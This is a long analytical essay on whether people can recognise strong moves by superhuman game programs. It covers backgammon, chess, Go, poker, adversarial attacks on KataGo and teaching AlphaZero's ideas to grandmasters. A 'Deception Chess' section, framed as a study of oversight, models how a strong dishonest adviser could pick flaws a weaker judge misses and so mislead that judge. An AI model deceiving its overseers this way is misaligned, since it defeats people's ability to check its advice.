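Tesauro's program TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In 1991 it played 51 games against three leading players and lost by an average of a quarter of a point per game. An ordinary win is worth one point. By 1995 a later version had lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

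Its most visible effect was on the opening. For about 30 years, nearly all experts who began with a throw of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to "slot", moving a single piece to a valuable point near home. The opponent may hit that piece and send it back to the start, but if they miss, the player can quickly build a strong blocking position. TD-Gammon preferred to "split", using the 1 to separate the two pieces furthest from home.

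In 1992 Robertie published an article that used a rollout, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. Splitting had better average results than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

Robertie estimated that the first version of TD-Gammon would still lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to the best human players, so the experts were not simply deferring to a stronger player, as Go commentators may have done with AlphaGo. They had statistical evidence and then results of their own, so we can infer little from the change about whether they would have recognised the better opening move unaided. Their near-unanimous preference for slotting suggests that they would not have.

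Another case comes closer to measuring this. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, threw a double 4, which gave him four moves of four spaces each. He used two of them to hit an opposing piece and secure a point, and the other two to move two pieces forward into a blocking position. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon would have made the same first two moves but then advanced the two pieces at the back. In its rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's.

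Tesauro writes that traditional thinking would have rejected TD-Gammon's play. The program gave up a defensive point and passed over a blocking point, and experts rated both more highly than the points it held instead. The commentators approved the weaker play, but nobody had shown them the alternative, so Tesauro is predicting how they would have done on a recognition test. He was also writing about his own program, and that program's rollout was used to determine which play was stronger. Still, most experts accepted the result, and some revised their view of the defensive point.

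The dice help explain how experts could agree on a mistake for so long. Suppose the winner of each game gains one point and the loser loses one. If two plays are each tried in *n* games and the chances are nearly even, the difference between their average results has a standard error of about √(2/*n*). For a difference of 0.1 points to be twice its standard error, each play needs about 800 games from the same position. Nobody gets that much feedback about one middle-game position. Errors may therefore have been harder to notice in backgammon than in larger games without dice.

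Kit Woolsey, one of the best players and analysts of the time, thought TD-Gammon's advantage lay in vague positions that call for judgement. In technical positions, a person could often calculate the better play. This suggests that people had misjudged the value of familiar features of the board, since we would expect the opposite pattern if they failed mainly because they couldn't search far enough.

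### Shogi, chess and Go

Shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which makes the game much larger than chess. In 2017 the engine Ponanza won both games of a match against the reigning Meijin, the holder of one of shogi's most prestigious titles. Professionals also adopted ideas from engines. In 2020 the Japan Shogi Association gave its annual innovation prize to an attacking system built around a defensive formation named after elmo, the engine that won the 2017 computer championship.

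Chess programs had surpassed the best human players by 2005. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) notes that when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, many commentators described its play as more dynamic and human than that of earlier engines. By 2019, world champion Magnus Carlsen was saying that AlphaZero had influenced his style. Experts seem to have admired its long-term sacrifices from the start, although they saw them in games that AlphaZero had already won.

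Go professionals adopted some ideas faster still. Players often begin by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge of a corner. Teachers used to warn against an early invasion at the 3-3 point, diagonally behind that stone. The invader gets the corner, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, which players traditionally valued more. AlphaGo Master played the early invasion in some of the 60 online games it won against professionals around New Year 2017, and professionals were using it in tournaments within the year.

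The speed at which players accepted a move depends on much besides whether they recognised its strength. If slow acceptance meant a wide gap, these dates would put the narrowest gap in Go, the largest of the four games. But a backgammon rollout in the early 1990s usually took several hours of computing for one decision, whereas Go players soon had strong engines at home. AlphaGo had also beaten Lee Sedol before professionals saw the early invasion, while TD-Gammon still had to establish its reputation. Players may also copy a stronger player's opening without understanding it, or choose not to play one they recognise as good.

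### Poker and the missing best move

Hidden information makes the comparison harder because there may be no single best move to recognise. In poker, a player who bets only with good cards reveals when their cards are good, so a sound player also bets with some bad ones.

Suppose that 100 chips are in the middle on the last round, and a player with a hopeless hand can either give up or bluff by betting 100. The opponent has to pay 100 for a chance at 200, and breaks even by calling if one bet in three is a bluff. If the opponent then calls half the time, the bluff is worth

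1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 100 = 0

which is also the value of giving up. With both players at these frequencies, neither choice is better on any particular hand. The player makes a mistake only by bluffing too often or too rarely over many hands. A recognition test in poker would therefore have to ask judges to compare two strategies, which is a different task from comparing two moves on a board.

Discover reported in 2012 that poker programs dominated even great players when the rules limited the bets, but lost when people could bet any amount. That changed in 2017, when the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker without limits, over 120,000 hands. In 2019 its successor Pluribus beat professionals at tables of six. Pluribus often bet into the player who had led the previous round of betting. Poker players call this a "donk bet", after slang for a bad player, because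 they had regarded it as a beginner's mistake. Experts had misjudged this type of bet, but that does not show how often they misjudged it, or whether they misjudged moves more often than players of other games.

### Why agreement rates do not settle the matter

Rates of agreement between people and engines look more comparable. These are the main figures for chess and Go:

| Whose moves | Compared with | Agreement |
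|---|---|---|
| Online chess players rated 1100–1900 | Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15 | 33–41% |
| The same players | The strongest version of Leela tested | up to 46% |
| Chess professionals rated at least 2500 | Stockfish at depth 24 | 56.5% |
| Go professionals | AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | about 50% |

The first two rows come from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, the third from Sunde and colleagues' study of professional games, and the last from the DeepMind figure that Leech used in his argument about expertise.

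Whether the gap appears to shrink or grow in the larger game depends on which players are compared. The first and last rows show more agreement in Go, but replacing the online players with chess professionals reverses the result. Even within one study, the deepest Stockfish tested matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100.

Agreement rates also depend on the engine and its settings. Stockfish agreed with people more often when it looked one turn ahead than when it looked five ahead, and more often still at 15. Its agreement was almost the same at depths of 11, 13 and 15, although it plays considerably better at greater depths, so an agreement rate does not measure how far an engine is ahead of people. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a little search to their network Maia, its agreement with human moves fell by 5 to 10 points. AlphaGo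 Zero's figure comes from its network alone, while those for Stockfish include search.

The number of legal moves has a small direct effect, since a player who moved at random would match an engine about 3% of the time with 35 options and 0.4% with 250. Near-ties, which already weaken Leech's argument, have a much larger one. Suppose again that everyone plays perfectly and chooses at random among equally good moves. If 40% of chess positions have two best moves and the rest have one, the players agree in

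1 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 80%

of positions. If 70% of Go positions have three best moves, they agree in only

1 − 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 53%

of them. Agreement would be much lower in Go although nobody had made an error in either game.

The rate at which two strong engines agree provides a baseline for judging how often people and engines agree. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had the strongest version of Leela and the deepest-searching version of Stockfish choose moves in the same positions from online games, and the two agreed only 47% of the time. They disagreed about as often as Leela disagreed with amateurs. Most of the disagreement between people and engines in chess may therefore reflect choices between moves of similar value. To compare chess fairly with Go, we would need to know how often two strong Go engines agree in positions from professional games. Even then, the comparison would measure which moves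 people choose, not which moves they recognise as strong.

### Why Elo differences do not settle it either

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2882, and the best engines are rated about 3600 on lists based on games between engines, roughly 700 points higher. In Go, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero more than 1,400 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol. These figures alone don't show that the gap in Go is at least twice as wide.

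However, the same superiority produces different Elo leads in different games, partly because some games allow draws. If a perfect checkers program drew nine games out of ten against a great player and won the other, it would score 0.55 per game, a lead of about 35 points. No program could get much further ahead of that player. Go has no draws under its usual modern rules, so rating gaps can grow larger.

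The length of a game also affects the size of the lead. Suppose a backgammon player wins 55% of single games, again a lead of 35 points. In a match decided by the majority of 101 games, the same player would win about 84% of the time, a lead of about 290 points. The player's judgement is the same in both cases, but a small advantage is more likely to outweigh luck over many games. A game of Go has nearly twice as many turns as a game of chess, so a slight advantage on each move has more chances to add up.

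Comparing the best person with the best program is also hard in chess because the human and computer rating lists are based on largely separate sets of games. In Go, handicap stones allow direct tests against people, and the best professional seems to need only two or three. But nobody knows how many chess Elo points equal one Go stone, or how either unit relates to a score on a recognition test.

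### When people see depth in a bad move

Expert judges can also overrate a program. The usual example is the faulty rook move from Deep Blue's first game against Kasparov. In the popular version, told in Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, Kasparov took the move as a sign of very deep calculation, which unsettled him for the rest of the match.

The bug behind the move is well documented. The forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes the book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders. The program had selected a different rook move that would have prolonged the game, but the bug made it play one that lost at once. The same bug had lost the program a pawn in a training match, and the team fixed it that night. Murray Campbell, another builder, gave the same explanation in Foo's (2014) radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*.

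Its effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move, but he called the rest his own theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the theory ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. In his own book, as summarised in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), Kasparov says he dismissed the move as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing. If so, he judged it correctly. The story has also changed in the retelling, with TIME attributing a surprising move in the second game to the bug.

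That second game provides better evidence. Deep Blue mistakenly gave Kasparov a chance to draw by checking indefinitely, but he took its weak move for a strong one because a computer had played it, and he resigned. Both Greengard and Kasparov's book explain that he did not look for an escape because he assumed a computer would have seen it.

Earlier in the same game he seems to have made the opposite mistake. Deep Blue moved a bishop instead of its queen, and Kasparov suspected human help. According to the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, Kasparov thought the queen move won a pawn and that any computer would play it. Hyatt cites Deep Blue's log, in which the program ranked the queen move first until it searched more deeply. The queen move's score then fell from 55 to 32 hundredths of a pawn, and the bishop move scored 37. On Hyatt's reading, Kasparov misjudged an ordinary calculation. This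 one game contains an error in each direction, so it is hard to say whether experts in general trust programs too much or too little.

### Blunders that people can see

Go also provides cases in which a person can be right and a far stronger program wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program lets KataGo form a closed loop around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the loop. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the loop but fails to recognise the danger, and its predicted chance of winning stays high long after the loop is lost.

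The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong engines that lose to the same method.

KataGo's main training run has included positions of this kind since December 2022, but this has only partly helped. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the network from December 2023 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 27% when it searched 65,536. KataGo's developer then added more examples. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attacker, which won 56% of games against the network from May 2024 when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

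The researchers also tried to fix the weakness themselves by alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo withstood all the earlier attackers, but a new one beat it in 42% of games at the higher setting. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Another attack, of a different kind, got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no apparent reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched little.

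The researchers say people find these shapes easy to handle. This is their own assessment rather than a score from a panel of judges, but their expert's wins by hand support it. If a recognition test used KataGo's evaluation as the answer key, a judge who correctly saw the danger would lose a mark. Such positions are probably rare in ordinary games, because the researchers had to train programs specifically to reach them. Even so, anyone testing move recognition in Go should check the answer key with more than one method, and should doubt the key when strong players confidently reject an engine's move for a reason they can show on the board.

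### One test on three boards

The studies by Anderson, Sunde and McIlroy-Young and their colleagues used only chess, and the experiments by van Opheusden and colleagues used only four-in-a-row. To test the effect of size, a study should give the same judges the same task in several games that differ in little else. Go makes this possible because people play it under the same rules on 9-by-9, 13-by-13 and 19-by-19 boards, and KataGo can evaluate positions on all three. These boards have about 10^38, 10^79 and 10^170 legal positions respectively, so the smallest has fewer than chess and the other two have far more.

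The tester would draw positions at random from games between people of similar strength on each board. Each judge would see two unlabelled moves, KataGo's choice and a plausible alternative that loses, say, three points. KataGo would have to search both moves thoroughly, and a second engine would have to confirm which is better.

However, losing three points usually lowers the probability of winning more on a small board, because there is less time for later mistakes to outweigh the loss. The tester should therefore match some pairs by points and others by winning probability. A trend that appeared with only one kind of matching would probably come from the choice of unit.

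The number of judgements is manageable. To detect a fall from 75% correct on one board to 70% on another, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

7.84 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

judgements per board. Fifty players could provide these by judging 25 pairs on each board, though somewhat more would be prudent because answers from one player tend to resemble each other.

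Experience is the biggest complication, because serious players spend most of their time on the 19-by-19 board and know its patterns best. If they still recognised fewer strong moves there, the effect of size would have to outweigh their familiarity. If they did equally well on all three boards, the two effects might have cancelled out. Testing a second group, made up of beginners, could resolve this. The tester would randomly assign each beginner to learn on one board size, give them all the same hours of practice, and test each on the size they learned.

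Finally, the tester should record how much KataGo has to search in each position before it ranks the better move higher. If scores fall on larger boards overall but are the same on every board for pairs that need equal search, larger games would widen the gap only by producing hard positions more often. If scores fall even among pairs that need equal search, something else about the larger board would be making moves harder to judge.

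## Whether people recognise the move once they are shown the reasons

The judges in these tests see only the board. People who use an engine can usually also see the continuation it has calculated, and a coach or another program may explain the reasons in words. This help should close much of the gap if people reject strong moves mainly because they lack knowledge, but if they reject them because there is too much to calculate, it should help less as positions get harder.

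### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Schut and colleagues first had to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, and one of the lists the researchers used has 16,384 entries. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, and that the weighted sum is high when the idea is present. To find the weights, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same position. They then used a computer to look for weights, as many of them zero as possible, that gave the preferred line a higher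 sum at every step.

Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for a position in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) for its counterpart in the worse line. Putting all the weight on the second number separates them, by 5 to 3. If the same weights also separate good lines from bad ones in other positions, they probably capture something general, though the method does not describe it in words.

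To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then tried to teach each idea to an earlier version that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the ideas. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they could reconstruct them just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

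The grandmasters therefore studied only ideas that a program had already learned from examples. Someone who has to approve whatever an engine proposes doesn't get proposals selected in this way, so the results are closer to a best case.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four ideas in three phases. In the first, they solved four puzzles per idea without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines but no description of the idea. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

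| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

(For the fourth grandmaster the article prints a gain of 6 points. That fits 7 of 16, or 44%, whereas 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9.)

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if all 103 answers were independent. Puzzles about the same idea are not independent, so it is safer to compare scores by idea. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because with that mixture of rises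 and falls it cannot be much below 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The article describes no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or who studied unrelated AlphaZero games in between. The researchers did make the second comparison with their pupil program, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when they used examples of one idea. But we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a particular idea or learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but a dozen examples of quiet moves and long-term sacrifices probably still changed what the players looked for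 in the next dozen puzzles.

### From "not natural" to "very nice"

The scores measure whether grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves. What they wrote about the puzzles says more about recognition.

In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop goes to g5, Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

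That square matters because of the moves AlphaZero planned next. Black castles, there is an exchange in the centre, and White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 on the usual scale. Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, so White is better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

A judge who saw only the two bishop moves would have little reason to choose g5. AlphaZero's line shows the purpose of the detour, but it ends with White behind in material and nothing won by force. The judge still has to see that the final position favours White and trust that Black has nothing better along the way. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future participants play their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that they can investigate why their preferred move was worse.

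Another puzzle illustrated the same idea with a quiet queen move to d2. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster clearly explained that the move stopped a black knight from reaching a strong square, protected a pawn, and prepared to push the b-pawn later. The grandmaster added that this push was "not natural" because it opens the area in front of White's own king. He or she solved none of the four puzzles about the idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

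The grandmasters' other comments were mostly favourable. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described one as hard to spot even after they had seen it. This is weak evidence that they recognised strong moves, because they knew the moves were AlphaZero's. Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang also knew whose moves they were judging when they commented on AlphaGo's games.

In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move while solving a puzzle and then chose another. Move 37 left open whether people miss strong moves because they never think of them or because they consider and reject them. Here some of the best players in the world considered and rejected them, even with plenty of time. However, the researchers also marked an answer wrong if the move was right but the reasoning was not, so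 the scores understate how often the grandmasters picked the strong move.

One grandmaster still rejected AlphaZero's pawn push 58...g4 on practical grounds after seeing the line of play that supported it. The grandmaster may have been right, because a person who played it would have to find the next moves without AlphaZero's help.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Far more people have learned from engines in Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after both moves. The researchers then gave the professional's move a score of

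100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

so a move with a value loss of 3 percentage points scores 97.

The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. Before the rise, these new moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves by the same players at the same stage. After it, new moves improved by about 1.12 points and other moves by about 0.60, which cut the difference to about 0.09.

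A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to a large advantage by the middle of a game. The study covers the first 60 moves, of which each player makes 30, and 30 such gains total about 18 percentage points.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising an engine's openings without understanding them. The researchers offer several reasons to think that memory is not the whole explanation:

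- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's. The other 60% improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players replied better even when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice, which should have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.

These tests rule out the crudest form of memorisation, in which a player recites a whole opening, but they are less effective against a more realistic form. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, and a player can use one that an engine has recommended, such as the early invasion at the 3-3 point, even if the rest of the board is new. A player may also have memorised the answers to an opponent's likely departures from a standard sequence, or learned a sequence from a different engine, whose moves would be good without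 matching KataGo's. The second and third tests would count all of these as understanding.

Even so, a player has to decide which corner sequence suits the rest of the board, and professionals now seem to do this better. They learned from engines that gave moves and win rates but no verbal explanations. The study covered only the first 60 moves because earlier work suggested that professionals had learned mostly in that part of the game. We would expect their learning to be concentrated there if studying with an engine corrects players' opinions about familiar shapes more than it improves their ability to calculate in a new fight.

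The quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that players discovered better openings, failed to appreciate how good they were, and went back to worse ones. If so, professionals played strong moves in real games without recognising how strong they were.

### Explanations written by language models

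Grandmasters and Go professionals had to work out the reasons for themselves from lines of play and numbers. Language models can explain moves in words, but a fluent explanation may be wrong. Ori Press and Alexander Golubev tested such explanations in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, which proposes a way to score them without asking anyone whether they sound convincing.

The 100 positions came from master games, and each had a best move that gave a modest advantage and an alternative at least 75 centipawns worse. Stockfish played on from both moves. A language model was given four of the resulting positions after the best move and four after the alternative, and had to name a feature present in the first group and absent from the second. It wrote the feature as a short program that returns true or false for any position.

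The researchers then ran that program on 24 positions the model had not seen. Eight came from play after the best move and eight from play after the alternative. The last eight also came from play after the best move, but after the player with the advantage had lost that advantage by making a weaker move. The program should answer true for the first eight and false for the other 16. Its score is its lowest success rate across the three groups.

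The third group rules out features that are true but irrelevant. Suppose Black has a pawn on d6 in every position after the best move and in none after the alternative. The feature "Black has a pawn on d6" then classifies every position in the first two groups correctly. But the pawn is probably still there after Black has lost the advantage through a mistake, and if so, the feature gets every position in the third group wrong and scores 0%.

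When the researchers simply asked eight current models for features, the average score was 7.9%. Fable 5 scored lowest, at 3.1%. One feature it gave was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5.

Press and Golubev's own method has the model propose general features over 100 rounds. It tests each feature on 200,000 positions, half of them winning and half losing for the player to move, and keeps only those that are more common in the winning positions. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, the method picks features that are informative in general and fit the position well. This raised the average to 23.5% and Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of the eight.

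These percentages are useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on their own. A program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%, because each of its three success rates would usually be near 50% and the score is the lowest of the three. Real features do worse because they tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so they get one group nearly all right and another nearly all wrong. A score of 29.6% therefore does not mean that an explanation is right 29.6% of the time, and a low score does not always mean that the model's description of the board was false.

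The same method produced similar scores in Go, where Fable 5 improved from 15.9% to 31.4%. The positions and engines differed, so the scores can't be compared fairly between the games, but they give no sign that moves are harder to explain in Go, the larger game.

Fifteen titled chess players, nine of them FIDE Masters (two ranks below grandmaster), also compared the explanations. In each question they saw two positions and two explanations by the same model, one from each method, and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better. Over 232 choices, they preferred the new method's explanation 59.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%) and the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time (49.8% to 71.5%). Both intervals include 50%, so the players may have had no preference.

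The preference was stronger, at 74.6%, on questions where everyone who answered agreed. However, selecting unanimous questions tends to exaggerate any preference, and the interval is even wider because there were only 71 choices. When two players answered the same question, they agreed 63% of the time.

Press and Golubev did not ask the players to choose a move, so we do not know whether better explanations would have helped them recognise a strong one. A tester could find out by running the recognition test with and without explanations, and by supplying a fluent argument for the weaker move as well as the stronger. The explanations would have to raise the share of correct answers, since making participants more confident without making them more accurate would be useless or harmful.

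The real reasons for a strong move may not translate into familiar terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may encode concepts for which people have no words, or they may discard information that is no longer needed once a move has been selected. Press and Golubev avoid this problem because they do not claim that their features match the engine's reasoning, and a judge can use a correct reason even if the engine never did.

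### Advisers who may be lying

So far every explanation has come from somebody trying to help. *Deception Chess*, a forum post by an organiser who goes by Zane, describes a game with dishonest advisers. Alex, a weak player, played White against a chess program with advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose. Alex knew this, but not which adviser was which. Zane, who was the honest adviser, puts the group's ratings very roughly between 800 and 1600.

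Alex won, but at the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had paid more attention to the moves than to the people. He reported that the advisers suggested many moves he recognised as good but would not have considered himself. As Leike's principle predicts, he also said that judging these moves was much easier than finding them.

His judgements were less reliable than the result suggests:

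- At move 17 a liar proposed a pawn advance, nobody objected much, and Alex played it. It was his first big mistake. Zane had considered two replies but overlooked the one that Black played.
- At move 21 Zane recommended an active queen move. A liar who also thought it was best invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, so Alex played a quieter move. The engine later showed that the worry was justified and the quieter move was best.
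- At move 30 Zane recommended a sacrifice that he believed led to a simple win. The others were suspicious, and Alex chose something else.

In the second case, Alex picked the stronger move because of an argument that its author believed to be false. Alex also says he avoided risky positions, even when advisers strongly recommended them, because he knew some advisers were lying. This is sensible, but a judge who doubts an adviser's intentions will reject some strong moves whatever the explanation, especially those that look wrong at first.

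The liars gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to win Alex's trust, and the program lost before they could exploit that trust. One of them thought he could probably have ruined the game if it had lasted another 15 moves. Zane later wrote that he organised only two games, so Alex's win is weak evidence.

The game suggests that judging the advice works better than judging the adviser. Suppose an honest adviser recommends a bad move 10% of the time by accident, and a liar recommends one 15% of the time, counting both accidental and deliberate ones. A player would need about 680 recommendations from each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level, but a game of chess has only about 40.

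Two strong advisers are probably harder to tell apart than two weak ones. Strong players make fewer and smaller mistakes, so even when both are honest, the differences between their advice tend to be too small for a weak judge to see. A strong liar also has more control over which mistake to recommend.

Suppose a position contains ten bad moves, and the judge would notice the flaw in each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. A weak liar who picks one at random gets caught 80% of the time. A strong liar who can predict what the judge will miss gets caught only if the judge would notice all ten flaws, which has a probability of

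0.8^10 ≈ 11%

A strong liar would also not have rescued Alex at move 21 by accident.

The honest adviser gets stronger too, however, and can point out the flaw. If this convinces the judge in 70% of the cases the judge would have missed, the liar gets caught

11% + 0.7 × 89% ≈ 73%

of the time, which is nearly as often as the weak liar working without opposition. So a great deal depends on that 70%. It should be high when the flaw is a single reply that the judge can check on the board, such as the one Zane overlooked at move 17. It should be low when the flaw emerges only after 30 quiet moves, because the liar can then deny it just as convincingly as the honest adviser asserts it. Making both advisers stronger probably helps the judge in the first kind of position and hurts in the second.

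### Which failures an explanation can cure

Explanation works best when the judge has misunderstood the goal, because one sentence can correct the mistake. It should also work well when a move breaks a rule of thumb, if the reason for the exception is visible on the board, such as the pawn on h6. The judge can check both kinds of reason without trusting whoever gave them.

People take longer to recognise a move when they lack the concept behind it. The grandmasters solved nearly twice as many puzzles after the lesson but still missed more than half, even though they were among the best players in the world and the ideas had been chosen for being teachable. Go professionals improved over several years of working with engines. Both groups learned from many examples, which someone with a single decision to approve this afternoon will not have time to study.

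When a move's benefit comes much later, showing the judge a line of play makes the move's purpose clear, but the line is convincing only if the judge can rule out the opponent's other replies. Explanation should help less with these moves as complexity grows, because there are more replies to rule out. When a move needs an exact follow-up, an explanation can list the later moves, but it can't enable the judge to find new ones if the opponent does something unexpected.

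Explanations help least when two moves are close in strength. No feature that a person could name will reliably separate a move the engine rates at 52.4% from one it rates at 52.1%, so the judge can only decide whether to believe the engine's numbers. Press and Golubev excluded such pairs by requiring a difference of at least 75 centipawns.

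## Whether open-ended real-world problems widen the gap

A judge who doubts a chess move can ask for the continuation and play it through on a board, but someone judging a plan to shorten hospital queues has no comparable way to play it out. Real-world problems differ from games in at least five ways. Some of these differences make strong options harder to recognise, some reduce the advantage an AI could have, and some mainly make the gap harder to measure.

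### What changes outside games

Nobody can list everything a health minister might do about hospital queues in the way they could list the legal moves in a chess position, so strong options are much harder to find. But a judge in a recognition test sees only two options, so the number of possible options matters as little as it does in chess. Having no complete list is mostly a problem for the tester, who has no best option from which to measure value loss and can say only that one plan is better than another.

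Unknown causes do widen the gap. A judge who lacks the relevant fact, like the 10th-century observer with the blueprint of an air conditioner, can't get it by thinking longer. But unknown causes also limit the AI, which has to infer them from scattered evidence or wait for experiments. The gap is widest when the AI has worked out a cause that the judge has never heard of.

Disputed goals mainly make the gap harder to measure. Suppose one plan saves 50 lives a year and another cuts the average wait from six months to three. Two ministers can choose differently even if both understand exactly what each plan would do. When a Go player tries to win by more points and the engine tries only to win, stating the goal of the game resolves the disagreement. The ministers have no agreed goal, so a tester can check whether they know which plan would save more lives, but not whether they chose the better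 plan.

When results arrive late and depend partly on luck, the judge has more trouble recognising the better option, people gain less by choosing it, and the tester can't find out for years whether the judge was right.

Finally, governments and companies can rarely replay a decision, so people get little practice at judging them. Go professionals could study an engine's evaluations of thousands of positions, but a finance minister may see two currency crises in a career, too few to learn which rules of thumb have exceptions. AlphaZero's strength also came from replay, and no program can practise on millions of currency crises unless somebody builds an accurate simulation of one. The lack of replay therefore probably both widens the recognition gap and narrows the AI's real advantage.

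### How many cases it takes to see a small advantage

Take again the two plans that succeed 55% and 50% of the time. For an 80% chance of telling them apart with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases a researcher needs for each plan is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The second bracket measures how much the two plans' results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so larger differences need far fewer cases. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 380 cases per plan, and telling 90% from 50% takes about 17.

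The researcher needs about 3,120 cases in total. A game program can play that many games from a single position, and TD-Gammon's rollouts did something similar within hours in the early 1990s. A government that faced the same decision ten times a year would need 312 years, and by then the country would have changed too much for the early cases to be useful evidence.

A single result is almost worthless as evidence. Take a judge who thinks a plan is equally likely to be the 55% one or the 50% one, and then sees it succeed. The probability that it is the better plan rises from 50% to

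0.55 / (0.55 + 0.50) ≈ 52.4%

Ten successes in a row would raise it only to 72%.

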